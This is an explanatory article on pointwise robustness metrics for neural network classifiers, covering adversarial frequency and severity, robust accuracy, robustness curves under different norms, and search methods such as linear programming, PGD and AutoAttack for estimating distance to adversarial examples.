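# Pointwise robustness metrics for neural networks and how they differ from accuracy under noise

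## Two questions about a classifier near an input

The robustness of a neural network classifier is how reliable its predictions remain when its input changes slightly, whether from sensor noise, a different camera or a person trying to make the network fail. Researchers measure it in two main ways. Pointwise robustness metrics measure how far an input must move before the network's prediction changes. Accuracy under noise is the share of predictions that are right when inputs are randomly disturbed. For the same images, a network can have very high accuracy under noise and very poor pointwise robustness.

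### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier takes an input, here a vector x of n numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. A greyscale image is a vector with one number per pixel, so a 28 × 28 picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A neural network computes a score for each label from x, and its prediction, f(x), is the label with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with x, but the prediction changes abruptly at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie.

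Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels it "bright" or "dark", whichever scores higher. The score for "bright" is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the score for "dark" is always 3.5, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.5. The image (0.5, 0.6) has a "bright" score of 3.9, which is 0.4 higher than its "dark" score, so the classifier labels it "bright".

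Real networks have more complicated boundaries, though often of a related kind. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) plots the boundary of a small network with two-dimensional inputs and eight hidden units. These are rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so its boundary consists of straight pieces that meet at angles. With 784-dimensional inputs, the pieces are flat sheets that cannot be drawn.

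### Distance, pixel scales and noise

The distance from the two-pixel image to the line depends on the norm, the rule that turns a change r = x′ − x into a single length. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|. A norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input whose distance from x under the chosen norm is at most ε. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε.

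A radius can be interpreted only if its norm is known. From (0.5, 0.6), the boundary is 0.4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.08 away in L2 but only 0.4/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.057 away in L∞, because an L∞ limit lets both pixels change by the full amount at once. The gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels. With n pixels, a corner of the L∞ ball of radius ε lies at L2 distance ε√n from the centre, which is 28ε for an MNIST image.

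Comparing thresholds also requires knowing the pixel scale. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks take these values divided by 255. Bastani and colleagues use an L∞ threshold of 20 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.078 on the 0–1 scale. A common threshold for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. The threshold of 20 allows each pixel to change two and a half times as much. Some networks rescale their inputs again. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a change of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion. On the 0–1 scale, that step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

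Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds to each pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. A typical change to a pixel is about σ, but about one in twenty exceeds 2σ in size. When the number of pixels n is large, the L2 length of the whole noise vector stays close to σ√n, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 an L2 distance of about 2.8. The distribution is unbounded, so some draws land outside any ball around the image, however large.

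### "Every" against "on average", "unchanged" against "correct"

With these pieces in place, the two questions about a classifier near an input are:

- Does the prediction stay the same at every point of the norm ball?
- How often is the prediction right at random points around the input?

A rare failure affects the answers to the two questions differently. One failing point anywhere in the ball makes the answer about every point "no", but it barely changes an average over random points. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts whether a failure exists inside the ball with the proportion of the ball that fails.

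An average can also show something that a worst-case test leaves out. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans with some equipment noise. It resists every small change on 80% of the scans, but random noise often makes it misclassify the other 20%. They would rather have a network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall, even if far fewer scans are safe against every change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes something in between, which is to train for robustness to most disturbances and allow failure on a small share of them.

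The two questions also compare the new prediction with different labels. "The same" means equal to the network's original prediction, f(x), while "right" means equal to the true label, y. Either label can be used whether one checks every perturbation or takes an average, so there are four possible measurements. The two-pixel image can illustrate all four. Suppose its true label is "dark", so the classifier misclassifies the unperturbed image, and use an L2 ball of radius 0.05 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05.

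| | Unchanged (still "bright") | Correct ("dark") |
|---|---|---|
| At every point of the ball | Yes: f(x′) = f(x) throughout | No: f(x′) = y fails throughout |
| On average under noise | 94.5% of draws | 5.5% of draws |

The upper row holds because the boundary is 0.08 away, beyond the reach of a ball of radius 0.05. For the lower row, the noise shifts the "bright" score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The prediction flips when the score falls by more than 0.4, or 1.6 standard deviations, which happens in about 5.5% of draws.

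The prediction is the same throughout the ball but changes in 5.5% of draws because about 61% of the draws land outside the ball. Zhao's definition counts only disturbances within the radius, so a prediction that is unchanged at every point in the ball gives an average of 100%. An average of 100% still does not guarantee that the prediction is unchanged at every point, because random sampling may never hit the failures.

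If the true label had been "bright", the two columns would agree. They can differ only for inputs that the network gets wrong without noise. Over a whole test set, under the same noise, the "unchanged" and "correct" averages can therefore differ by at most the network's error rate on undisturbed inputs. That difference is small for a digit classifier with 2% error but can be large for a weak classifier. In the extreme case, the "unchanged" column is worthless because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a network that always gives the same incorrect prediction passes.

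In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier robust at x if its prediction is the same throughout the ball, and astute if the prediction is correct throughout. Astuteness implies robustness, because every point in the ball must then receive the same correct label.

Other authors are less careful about this distinction. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction equals f(x). *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper that Zhao co-authored, gives a formula that compares the prediction with y but describes it as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". Readers comparing published figures have to check the formula in each paper.

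### The assumption that the true label stays the same

Both questions assume that the disturbance is too small to change what the image really shows. Otherwise, a changed prediction might be right, and the label y might no longer fit. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) make this assumption explicit in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They distinguish three ways to judge the prediction at the disturbed input: comparing it with the original prediction, with the original true label, or with the disturbed input's own true label. Only a mismatch with the disturbed input's own label is guaranteed to be a mistake, but experimenters can rarely check for one because nobody has labelled the disturbed images. A mismatch with the original true label is a mistake if nearby inputs share a true label. A mismatch with the original prediction is a mistake if, in addition, the network classified the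 original input correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue for the assumption from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to depend on changes below that size. This argument justifies very small radii, but experiments mostly use larger ones, for which the evidence is empirical. Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest pair is 0.094 apart, or three times the radius, once they leave out three duplicate or very noisy images. No ball of the usual radius around one of these training images contains a training image of another class.

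That finding covers only images in the collections, however, and most points in a norm ball are not in any collection. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network within 8/255 and asked people to label the images that fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, a classifier that matched human judgement would score near 90% on this test, and one that scored 100% would be giving some images their original label when people would no longer do so.

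*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) treats that insensitivity, where the true label changes inside the ball but the prediction does not, as a failure in its own right. A measure that checks only whether the prediction is unchanged counts this as a success. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested a model trained for norm-ball robustness on images built to produce this failure. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. Both papers find that training a network to resist changes of prediction can make it more likely to keep its prediction when the true label changes. The assumption that the true label is constant inside the ball is reasonable at small radii on clean data, but it needs checking for each dataset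 and radius.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network with high test accuracy can be unreliable very close to its test images, although it had been natural to expect otherwise. For a given image, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They named the resulting inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs close to an original one and chosen so that the network's prediction on them changes or is wrong. Attacks on machine learning had been studied earlier (Diochnos and colleagues trace this work back to at least 2005), but here the altered images looked the same as the originals to a human eye.

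Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. On AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. (Multiplying the root-mean-square change by √n gives the L2 norm.) In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

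"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares random noise with changes chosen to cause errors. Three networks trained on halves of the MNIST training set had error rates of about 2% on ordinary test images. Chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel raised each network's error rate to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size (σ = 0.06) raised it only to between 2.2% and 2.6%, because a random direction seldom points towards the nearest part of the decision boundary. In a separate demonstration, noise with σ = 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the predictions were still correct.

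The changes also caused errors in networks trained on different data. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes found for one network to 0.1 per pixel and applied them to a network trained on the other half of the data, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size. An attacker might therefore succeed without access to the target network. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, but they said they did not know how often such inputs appear.

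Neither test accuracy nor a trial with random noise had revealed this, so the question about every point of the ball became urgent. It remains open even for small photographs. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues put the best accuracy on undisturbed CIFAR-10 images at about 100%, while their own network reached 74% under attacks within 8/255, the best result to that date.

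## Pointwise robustness and its summary statistics

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool a network on a given image. Bastani and colleagues turned the size of that change into a formal measure and added two statistics that summarise it over a dataset. Their definitions use the L∞ norm, but any norm works.

### Definitions

A classifier f is (x, ε)-robust if its prediction is the same throughout the norm ball of radius ε around x:

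f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

If this holds at one radius, it also holds at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. As ε grows from zero, there is therefore at most one changeover from robust to not robust. The pointwise robustness of f at x is the radius where that happens:

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust}.

The formula uses an infimum, the greatest lower bound, because a smallest failing radius may not exist. Two scores tie on the decision boundary, and the prediction may change there or only just beyond it, depending on how the classifier breaks ties. For the two-pixel image in the previous section, ρ is the distance to the boundary line.

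To summarise ρ over many inputs, Bastani and colleagues choose a threshold ε within which a good classifier should have no adversarial examples. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution fails at this threshold:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε].

The adversarial severity is the mean pointwise robustness of the inputs that fail:

μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε].

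Severity leaves out the other inputs on the grounds that once a classifier is robust at the threshold, it does not matter by how much. With a test set X, the estimates are a proportion and an average:

φ̂ = (number of x in X with ρ(f, x) ≤ ε) / (number of x in X)

μ̂ = (sum of ρ(f, x) over the x that fail) / (number of x that fail)

Both assume that ρ is known. For large networks it usually is not, so researchers substitute the distance to the nearest failure found by a search, which can overestimate ρ but never underestimate it. A certified radius gives a lower bound on ρ.

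A smaller severity μ is worse, because the nearest failures are closer. But Bastani and colleagues say that a network whose failures mostly lie near the threshold has low severity, meaning that the failures are mild, although its μ is high. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats both usages, so it is safest to go by the value of μ rather than the word "severity".

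### The selection effect in severity

Suppose a test set has five images with ρ = 3, 6, 12, 18 and 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and ε is 20, the threshold in the 2016 paper. Four of the five images fail, so the frequency is 80% and the severity is (3 + 6 + 12 + 18)/4 = 9.75. If further training raises only the fourth image's ρ, from 18 to 25, the frequency improves to 60%. But the severity falls to (3 + 6 + 12)/3 = 7, which looks worse even though no image became less robust.

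This happens because severity is an average over the failing images only, and the training changed which images fail. The image that stopped failing had been the mildest failure, so the average of the rest is lower. The same effect can make worse robustness look like an improvement. If the fifth image's ρ had instead dropped from 30 to 19, all five would fail and the severity would rise to 11.6.

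| ρ of the five images | Frequency at 20 | Severity at 20 | Mean of ρ, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 12, 18, 30 | 80% | 9.75 | 11.8 |
| 3, 6, 12, 25, 30 | 60% | 7 | 12.2 |
| 3, 6, 12, 18, 19 | 100% | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The effect may well be present in real results. When Bastani and colleagues trained an MNIST network further on adversarial examples, its frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03% and its severity from 12.4 to 11.7. If the images that stopped failing had an average ρ of about 14, removing them from the average would explain the whole drop in severity. The published averages do not rule out that some other images also became less robust.

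The last column of the table avoids the problem by averaging ρ over all the images, counting every ρ above the threshold ε as ε. This capped mean equals φμ + (1 − φ)ε, and it can fall only if some image's ρ falls. When two networks have the same frequency, the one with the larger severity has the larger capped mean. That supports Bastani and colleagues' recommendation to use frequency as the main statistic and severity to separate networks whose frequencies are similar. Comparing severities is unreliable when the frequencies are far apart.

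### Stable predictions and correct predictions

None of these definitions mentions the true label y. Robust accuracy does: it is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their norm ball. Its complement, the share with an error somewhere in the ball, is the robust error. A prediction that is correct throughout the ball is correct at x and does not change, so

robust accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y and f is (x, ε)-robust].

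The quantity 1 − φ is the probability of the second condition alone, apart from ties at exactly distance ε. It is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, exceeding it by the share of inputs that the network gets wrong throughout the ball. As with the averages under noise, this share cannot exceed the network's ordinary error rate.

In the first row of the table, only the image with ρ = 30 is robust at a threshold of 20. The network's robust accuracy is 20% if it labels that image correctly and zero if it doesn't, but the frequency is 80% either way. If the label is wrong, the misclassified image also has the largest ρ in the set. And if the nearest different prediction were the correct one, ρ would be the distance to a correction, although it is meant to measure the distance to a failure.

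The classifier from the previous section that always gives the same label has infinite ρ everywhere, because its label doesn't change at any radius and the infimum of an empty set is infinite by convention. Its frequency is zero at every threshold, and its severity is undefined because there are no failures to average. Despite these scores, it is right only 10% of the time on a dataset with ten equally common classes. Anyone who reports ρ or frequency therefore has to report ordinary accuracy as well.

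Some researchers instead assign initially misclassified images a distance of zero, as Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) do in their plots in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*. The share of images at distance ε or less is then the robust error.

### The curve of frequency against ε

Plotting φ(f, ε) against ε uses all the information in the ρ values, whereas a single threshold uses little of it. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of ρ, so its height at each ε is the share of inputs whose prediction can change within that distance. For the first set of five images, the curve is a step function that rises by 20 percentage points at each of ε = 3, 6, 12, 18 and 30.

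The curve also determines severity. If A is the area under it from 0 to ε, then μ(f, ε) = ε − A/φ(f, ε). In the example, A is 8.2, so severity is 20 − 8.2/0.8 = 9.75, as before. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a short later version of the 2016 paper by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, leaves out severity and plots the frequency curve.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls this plot the margin curve and distinguishes it from the robustness curve, which plots robust error against ε. The margin curve starts at zero, since no prediction changes without a disturbance, while the robustness curve starts at the ordinary error rate. The gap between them is the share of inputs that are wrong throughout the ball, so it can only narrow as the ball grows.

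The whole curve is useful because the curves of two networks can cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked five CIFAR-10 networks released by other researchers. The networks have the same small architecture but were trained differently. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training, and one was trained to minimise a robust loss, a bound on the worst loss in the ball. The other two used margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One of them combined it with adversarial training, and the other applied it to several norms at once. The table gives the five networks' robust errors under L∞, where lower is better.

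| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margin, several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255 and the worst of the four special methods at 8/255. Both thresholds are within the range used in published work on CIFAR-10, so a researcher could support either ranking by choosing one of them. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of thresholds with no value in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every threshold in the first set and the other does better at every threshold in the second.

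Few papers reported enough thresholds for readers to detect a crossing. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported a single threshold and only five covered thresholds extensively. (They call a result at one threshold a "point-wise measure", which is a different use of the word from pointwise robustness.) The curve can also show when training is too closely fitted to one threshold. For two networks trained with margin regularisation and adversarial training, on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, the slope of the curve changes at about the threshold used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that the training may have moved the boundary just past that distance, which lowers the robust error there without otherwise improving the network much.

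### How the norm changes the ranking

Changing the norm can reverse the robustness ranking of two classifiers at a single input. The classifier from the previous section labels a two-pixel image "bright" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is greater than 3.5. A second classifier uses only the first pixel and labels the image "bright" when x₁ is greater than 0.43. For the image (0.5, 0.6), the second classifier's boundary is 0.07 away under both norms, because the shortest route changes only one pixel. The first classifier's boundary is 0.08 away under L2 and 0.057 away under L∞, so the first classifier is more robust than the second under L2 but less robust under L∞.

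Göpfert and colleagues give the general formulas for a linear classifier with boundary w·x + b = 0. In each case, the distance from x is |w·x + b| divided by a measure of the weights w:

- Under L2, the divisor is the L2 norm of w.
- Under L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the divisor is the largest absolute weight.

Spreading the weight over many pixels makes a classifier look less robust under L∞ relative to L2. The L2 distance is √n times the L∞ distance when all n pixels have equal weight, and the two distances are equal when all the weight is on one pixel.

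For any one linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the ε axis of its robustness curve. When the decision boundary is nonlinear, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabolic boundary so that each is at L2 distance 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from zero to one at ε = 1, but the L∞ and L1 curves rise gradually because those distances vary from point to point.

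Risse and colleagues found reversals in trained networks too. On CIFAR-10, a network that combined margin regularisation with adversarial training for L2 was more robust than the network regularised for several norms at an L∞ threshold of 2/255, but less robust at an L2 threshold of 0.1. Both thresholds are typical of published work. The norm may not be the only cause, since the ranking of the networks they compared also depends on the threshold within each norm.

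For every classifier, a prediction that is stable within L∞ distance ε is also stable within L2 distance ε, because the L∞ length of a change is never greater than its L2 length. This is a weak guarantee for images. An L∞ result at 8/255 only guarantees stability up to an L2 distance of 0.031, while changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.7. The norm should therefore match the disturbance that matters in use, if that disturbance is known.

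### Mean adversarial distance and latent distance

Mean adversarial distance is the average of ρ over all inputs, with no threshold. Siedel and colleagues argue for it with two classifiers that both have a robust accuracy of 0% at a given ε. On every image, one fails only when the perturbation is close to ε, while the other fails under tiny perturbations. The mean distance distinguishes them because it is larger for the first. It also avoids the selection effect. In the example above, raising the fourth image's ρ from 18 to 25 raises the mean from 13.8 to 15.2.

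Because the mean has no threshold, a few very stable inputs can dominate it. If the fifth image's ρ were 130 instead of 30, the mean would rise from 13.8 to 33.8, although the four images that are easiest to attack would be no more robust. A single input with infinite ρ makes the mean infinite. When no attack succeeds on an image, Siedel and colleagues plot it with the largest distance found for any other image.

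They estimated the mean distance for CIFAR-10 networks using 500 images. Under L2, it was 0.146 for a network with standard training, 0.305 for one trained with added noise and other random alterations of the images, and 1.78 for an adversarially trained network. The network trained with random alterations had about twice the mean distance of the standard one under L1, L2 and L∞, so changing the norm does not always change the ranking.

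*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) defines "adversarial severity" as the mean pointwise robustness over all inputs. Bastani and colleagues average only over inputs that fail, so severities from the two papers are not comparable.

The main proposal of Buzhinsky and colleagues is to measure distance between latent codes rather than between pixels. A latent code is a short vector that a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network, turns into a realistic image. Small changes to the code alter features meaningful to people, such as shape or style, whereas small changes to pixels mostly look like faint noise. They start from the code of a generated or real image and look for a nearby code whose image the classifier labels differently. They use a separate code distribution for each class,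 so the changed image should still belong to the original class.

In tests of five classifiers on each of three image tasks, robustness in the latent space was associated with ordinary accuracy but not with conventional robustness in pixels. A network can therefore do well on one distance and poorly on the other. For classifiers with greater conventional robustness, however, the smallest latent changes that fooled them produced images further from the original, both in pixels and to the eye. The latent measure also depends on the quality of the generative model. If the model for the digit 3 sometimes generates a 5, a classifier that correctly answers "5" is counted as failing.

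### The objection from excessive invariance

A larger ρ counts as better in all these measures, even when a network keeps its prediction after the true label has changed, which is the failure described in the previous section. Let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that people would put in another class. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its prediction at about that distance.

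In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, meaning one whose input can be recovered exactly from its final layer. Part of that layer holds the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored part from another and ran the network backwards. Each resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They also searched for this kind of failure in a standard photograph classifier that is not invertible, and found it there too.

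Those changes had no size limit, so they do not show that a norm ball of ordinary radius contains such images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered MNIST digits to look like other digits while staying within a fixed L∞ distance, then asked 40 people to label the results. At a distance of 0.4, people gave a new label to 37% of the images altered by an algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

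The previous section described a network that had low agreement with people. That network came with a proof that it labels 87% of MNIST test images correctly throughout a ball of radius 0.4. When the algorithm altered images by that distance, the network kept the original label on 96% of them, including most of those that people had relabelled. The proof is valid, but "correctly" here means matching the original image's label, which no longer fits every image in the ball. Among the images that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. That comparison used a few dozen images at most, but the other robust networks in the study also did worse than the ordinary one.

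The main reply is to keep ε small. Bastani and colleagues define their measure for changes too small to affect how people classify the image, and frequency depends only on changes within the threshold. If no true label changes within ε, the objection does not apply to frequency at that ε, as Tramèr and colleagues accept. The 2016 threshold of 20 is about 0.078 on the 0–1 scale, roughly a quarter of the smaller distance in the human study. Göpfert and colleagues add that people often cannot see changes with a small norm, so robustness to them is a reasonable lower bound on robustness as people would judge it, though they consider it only a starting point for analysis.

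The reply works for frequency and severity at a well-chosen threshold. It does not work for mean adversarial distance, which has no threshold and keeps improving as ρ grows past ε\*(x). Even a well-chosen threshold excludes some harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways that have the same L2 length. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is invisible to the eye. An ε small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noise, so a network could fail on harmless changes of that size without affecting its frequency. They also prove that finding a distance that always ranks changes as people would is as hard as solving the classification task.

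Training with a small ε can also have side effects outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for L∞ robustness at radii below 0.1 were more likely than an ordinary network to keep the original label on digits that had been changed by more than the training radius, enough that people labelled them differently. Frequency at a threshold of 0.1 would reflect the benefit of that training but not this side effect.

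## Estimating pointwise robustness by search

An adversarial example x′ gives only an upper bound on ρ, because the nearest failure can't be further away than x′: ρ(f, x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖. A search that finds nothing gives no guarantee, because a better search might succeed. Measured robustness therefore depends partly on the search, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is.

A search can greatly underestimate how often a network has adversarial examples. Bastani and colleagues tried three searches on LeNet, an early image classifier, using the 10,000 MNIST test images and a threshold of 20 on the 0–255 scale. The quickest, from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by 20 in one step, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. It found an adversarial example for one image, a frequency of 0.01%. Szegedy and colleagues' search, which uses the L-BFGS optimisation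 algorithm, gave 1.32%, and Bastani and colleagues' own method gave 7.15%. Since a search can miss adversarial examples but can't report false ones, the true frequency is at least 7.15%.

A weak search can make severity too high or too low, because it overestimates distances but also leaves some failing images out of the average. For LeNet, severity was 11.9 with L-BFGS and 12.4 with the new method, probably because many of the extra failures the new method found were close to the threshold.

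### The linear-programming method

L-BFGS search minimises the network's loss for a chosen wrong label plus a constant c times the length of the change to the input. It repeats this for different values of c. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the search can return an adversarial example that is much further from the original input than the nearest one. Bastani and colleagues replaced this with a problem that a standard solver can solve exactly, but that covers only part of the input space.

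Their method relies on the linear regions described in the first section. Each region corresponds to one combination of rectified linear units that are "on" (passing on a positive input) or "off" (outputting zero). A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, and solving the problem for every combination would give ρ exactly, but k runs to thousands even in small image classifiers. Bastani and colleagues solve it for one combination, the one that occurs at x itself:

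1. Run the network on x and record whether each unit is on or off.
2. Require every unit to keep that state. Each requirement is a linear inequality, and together they mark out a convex region around x in which all the scores are linear functions of the pixels.
3. Take the label with the second-highest score at x as the target, and require its score to be at least as high as every other label's. These are linear inequalities too.
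4. Find the smallest t for which some x′ meets all the requirements and has −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every pixel i.

The smallest t is the estimate of ρ, and the x′ that achieves it is the adversarial example. Minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints is a linear program, and solvers can find its true minimum. For any given image, most of the inequalities don't affect the solution. Bastani and colleagues therefore start with only the equations that link one layer to the next, solve, add whichever inequalities the solution violates, and solve again. This cut the time per MNIST image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds, roughly the same as L-BFGS.

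Fixing the units' states can exclude the nearest failure from the search. Suppose a network has one input pixel x and one unit, h = max(0, x − 0.6). The score for label A is x − 0.2 and the score for label B is 9h. At x = 0.5 the unit is off and the scores are 0.3 and 0, so the network predicts A. The scores tie at x = 0.2, a distance of 0.3, and again at x = 0.65, a distance of 0.15, because the unit switches on above 0.6. The linear program keeps the unit off, so it searches only x ≤ 0.6 and returns 0.3, twice the true ρ. With a threshold of 0.2, it would wrongly count this input as robust. In other cases the search region contains no failure, so the program has no solution.

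Targeting the second-ranked label can also miss the nearest failure. Suppose the second-ranked label's score is 1 point below the top label's, and the gap shrinks by 2 points per unit of L∞ distance. The third-ranked label's score is 2 points below the top label's, but that gap shrinks by 10 points per unit. The second-ranked label reaches the top label's score at a distance of 0.5, and the third-ranked label reaches it at 0.2. Running the program once for every label would remove this error, but Bastani and colleagues skipped this to save time.

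### What the 2016 measurements found

Bastani and colleagues then used both searches to train more robust networks. In each round they generated adversarial examples for the training images, added them to the training set, and trained LeNet further at a lower learning rate. The table gives the results after two rounds.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
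| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained further on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained further on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network trained on L-BFGS examples had a quarter fewer failures than the original when tested with L-BFGS, the best result of the three networks. But the linear program found almost as many failures in it as in the original. The network had overfitted to one attack. It resisted the examples that L-BFGS finds, but other adversarial examples remained about as close to the inputs as before. Most work at the time had this weakness because researchers generally tested a network with the algorithm they had used to train it.

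The same suspicion applies to the bottom row. For the network trained on examples found by the linear program, the frequency falls by 30% when measured with the linear program, but by 15% when measured with L-BFGS, which was not used in that training. Some of the improvement is therefore real, though it may be smaller than 30%.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy. The linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image and gave a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82. One round of further training improved these only slightly, to 59.6% and 3.88, and lowered accuracy to 90.35%.

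The 2016 frequency of 61.5% was probably much too low. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, less than half the 2016 threshold of 20/255. That is a different network, but it would be surprising if nearly 40% of images were safe at 20/255 on the older one. The search likely missed failures because it was confined to the linear region around each image. A deep network has so many units that a small change to the image is enough to switch one of them and leave that region. The low severity fits this explanation, since a search confined to a small region can only find failures that are very close.

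### Fixed-radius and minimum-distance attacks

Later attacks search beyond a single linear region, recomputing the gradient as they move through the input space. They are either fixed-radius attacks, which search for any failure within a given ε, or minimum-distance attacks, which search for the nearest failure.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-radius attack. Under L∞, it starts at x or at a random point in the norm ball and takes many small steps. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then sets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range to the nearest allowed value. For each image, the attack either finds a failure within ε or doesn't. PGD doesn't try to minimize the change, so the examples it finds tend to lie near the edge of the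 ball. It can estimate frequency or robust accuracy at the chosen ε, but not severity or mean distance.

AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks, and it counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in their loss function. The third is FAB, a minimum-distance attack. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, without using gradients. AutoAttack became the usual standard for comparing networks because it has no settings to tune.

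Minimum-distance attacks return a distance for each image. They differ in how they look for a short change:

- DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, jumps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear approximation and repeats until the prediction changes. It stops at the first failure it reaches.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the length of the change plus a penalty that disappears once a wrong label has the highest score. Like L-BFGS, it has to try several weights for the penalty.
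- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also uses linear approximations of the boundary, but it pulls each new point back towards x and continues after its first success.
- FMN (fast minimum-norm) takes gradient steps inside a ball whose radius shrinks after a success and grows after a failure.

The distances give an upper bound on ρ for every image, so one run gives estimates of the whole frequency curve, the severity and the mean distance. A distance of at most ε also shows that the image has an adversarial example within radius ε. Estimating ρ with a fixed-radius attack takes more work, because the attack has to be repeated at different radii to find the smallest one at which it succeeds.

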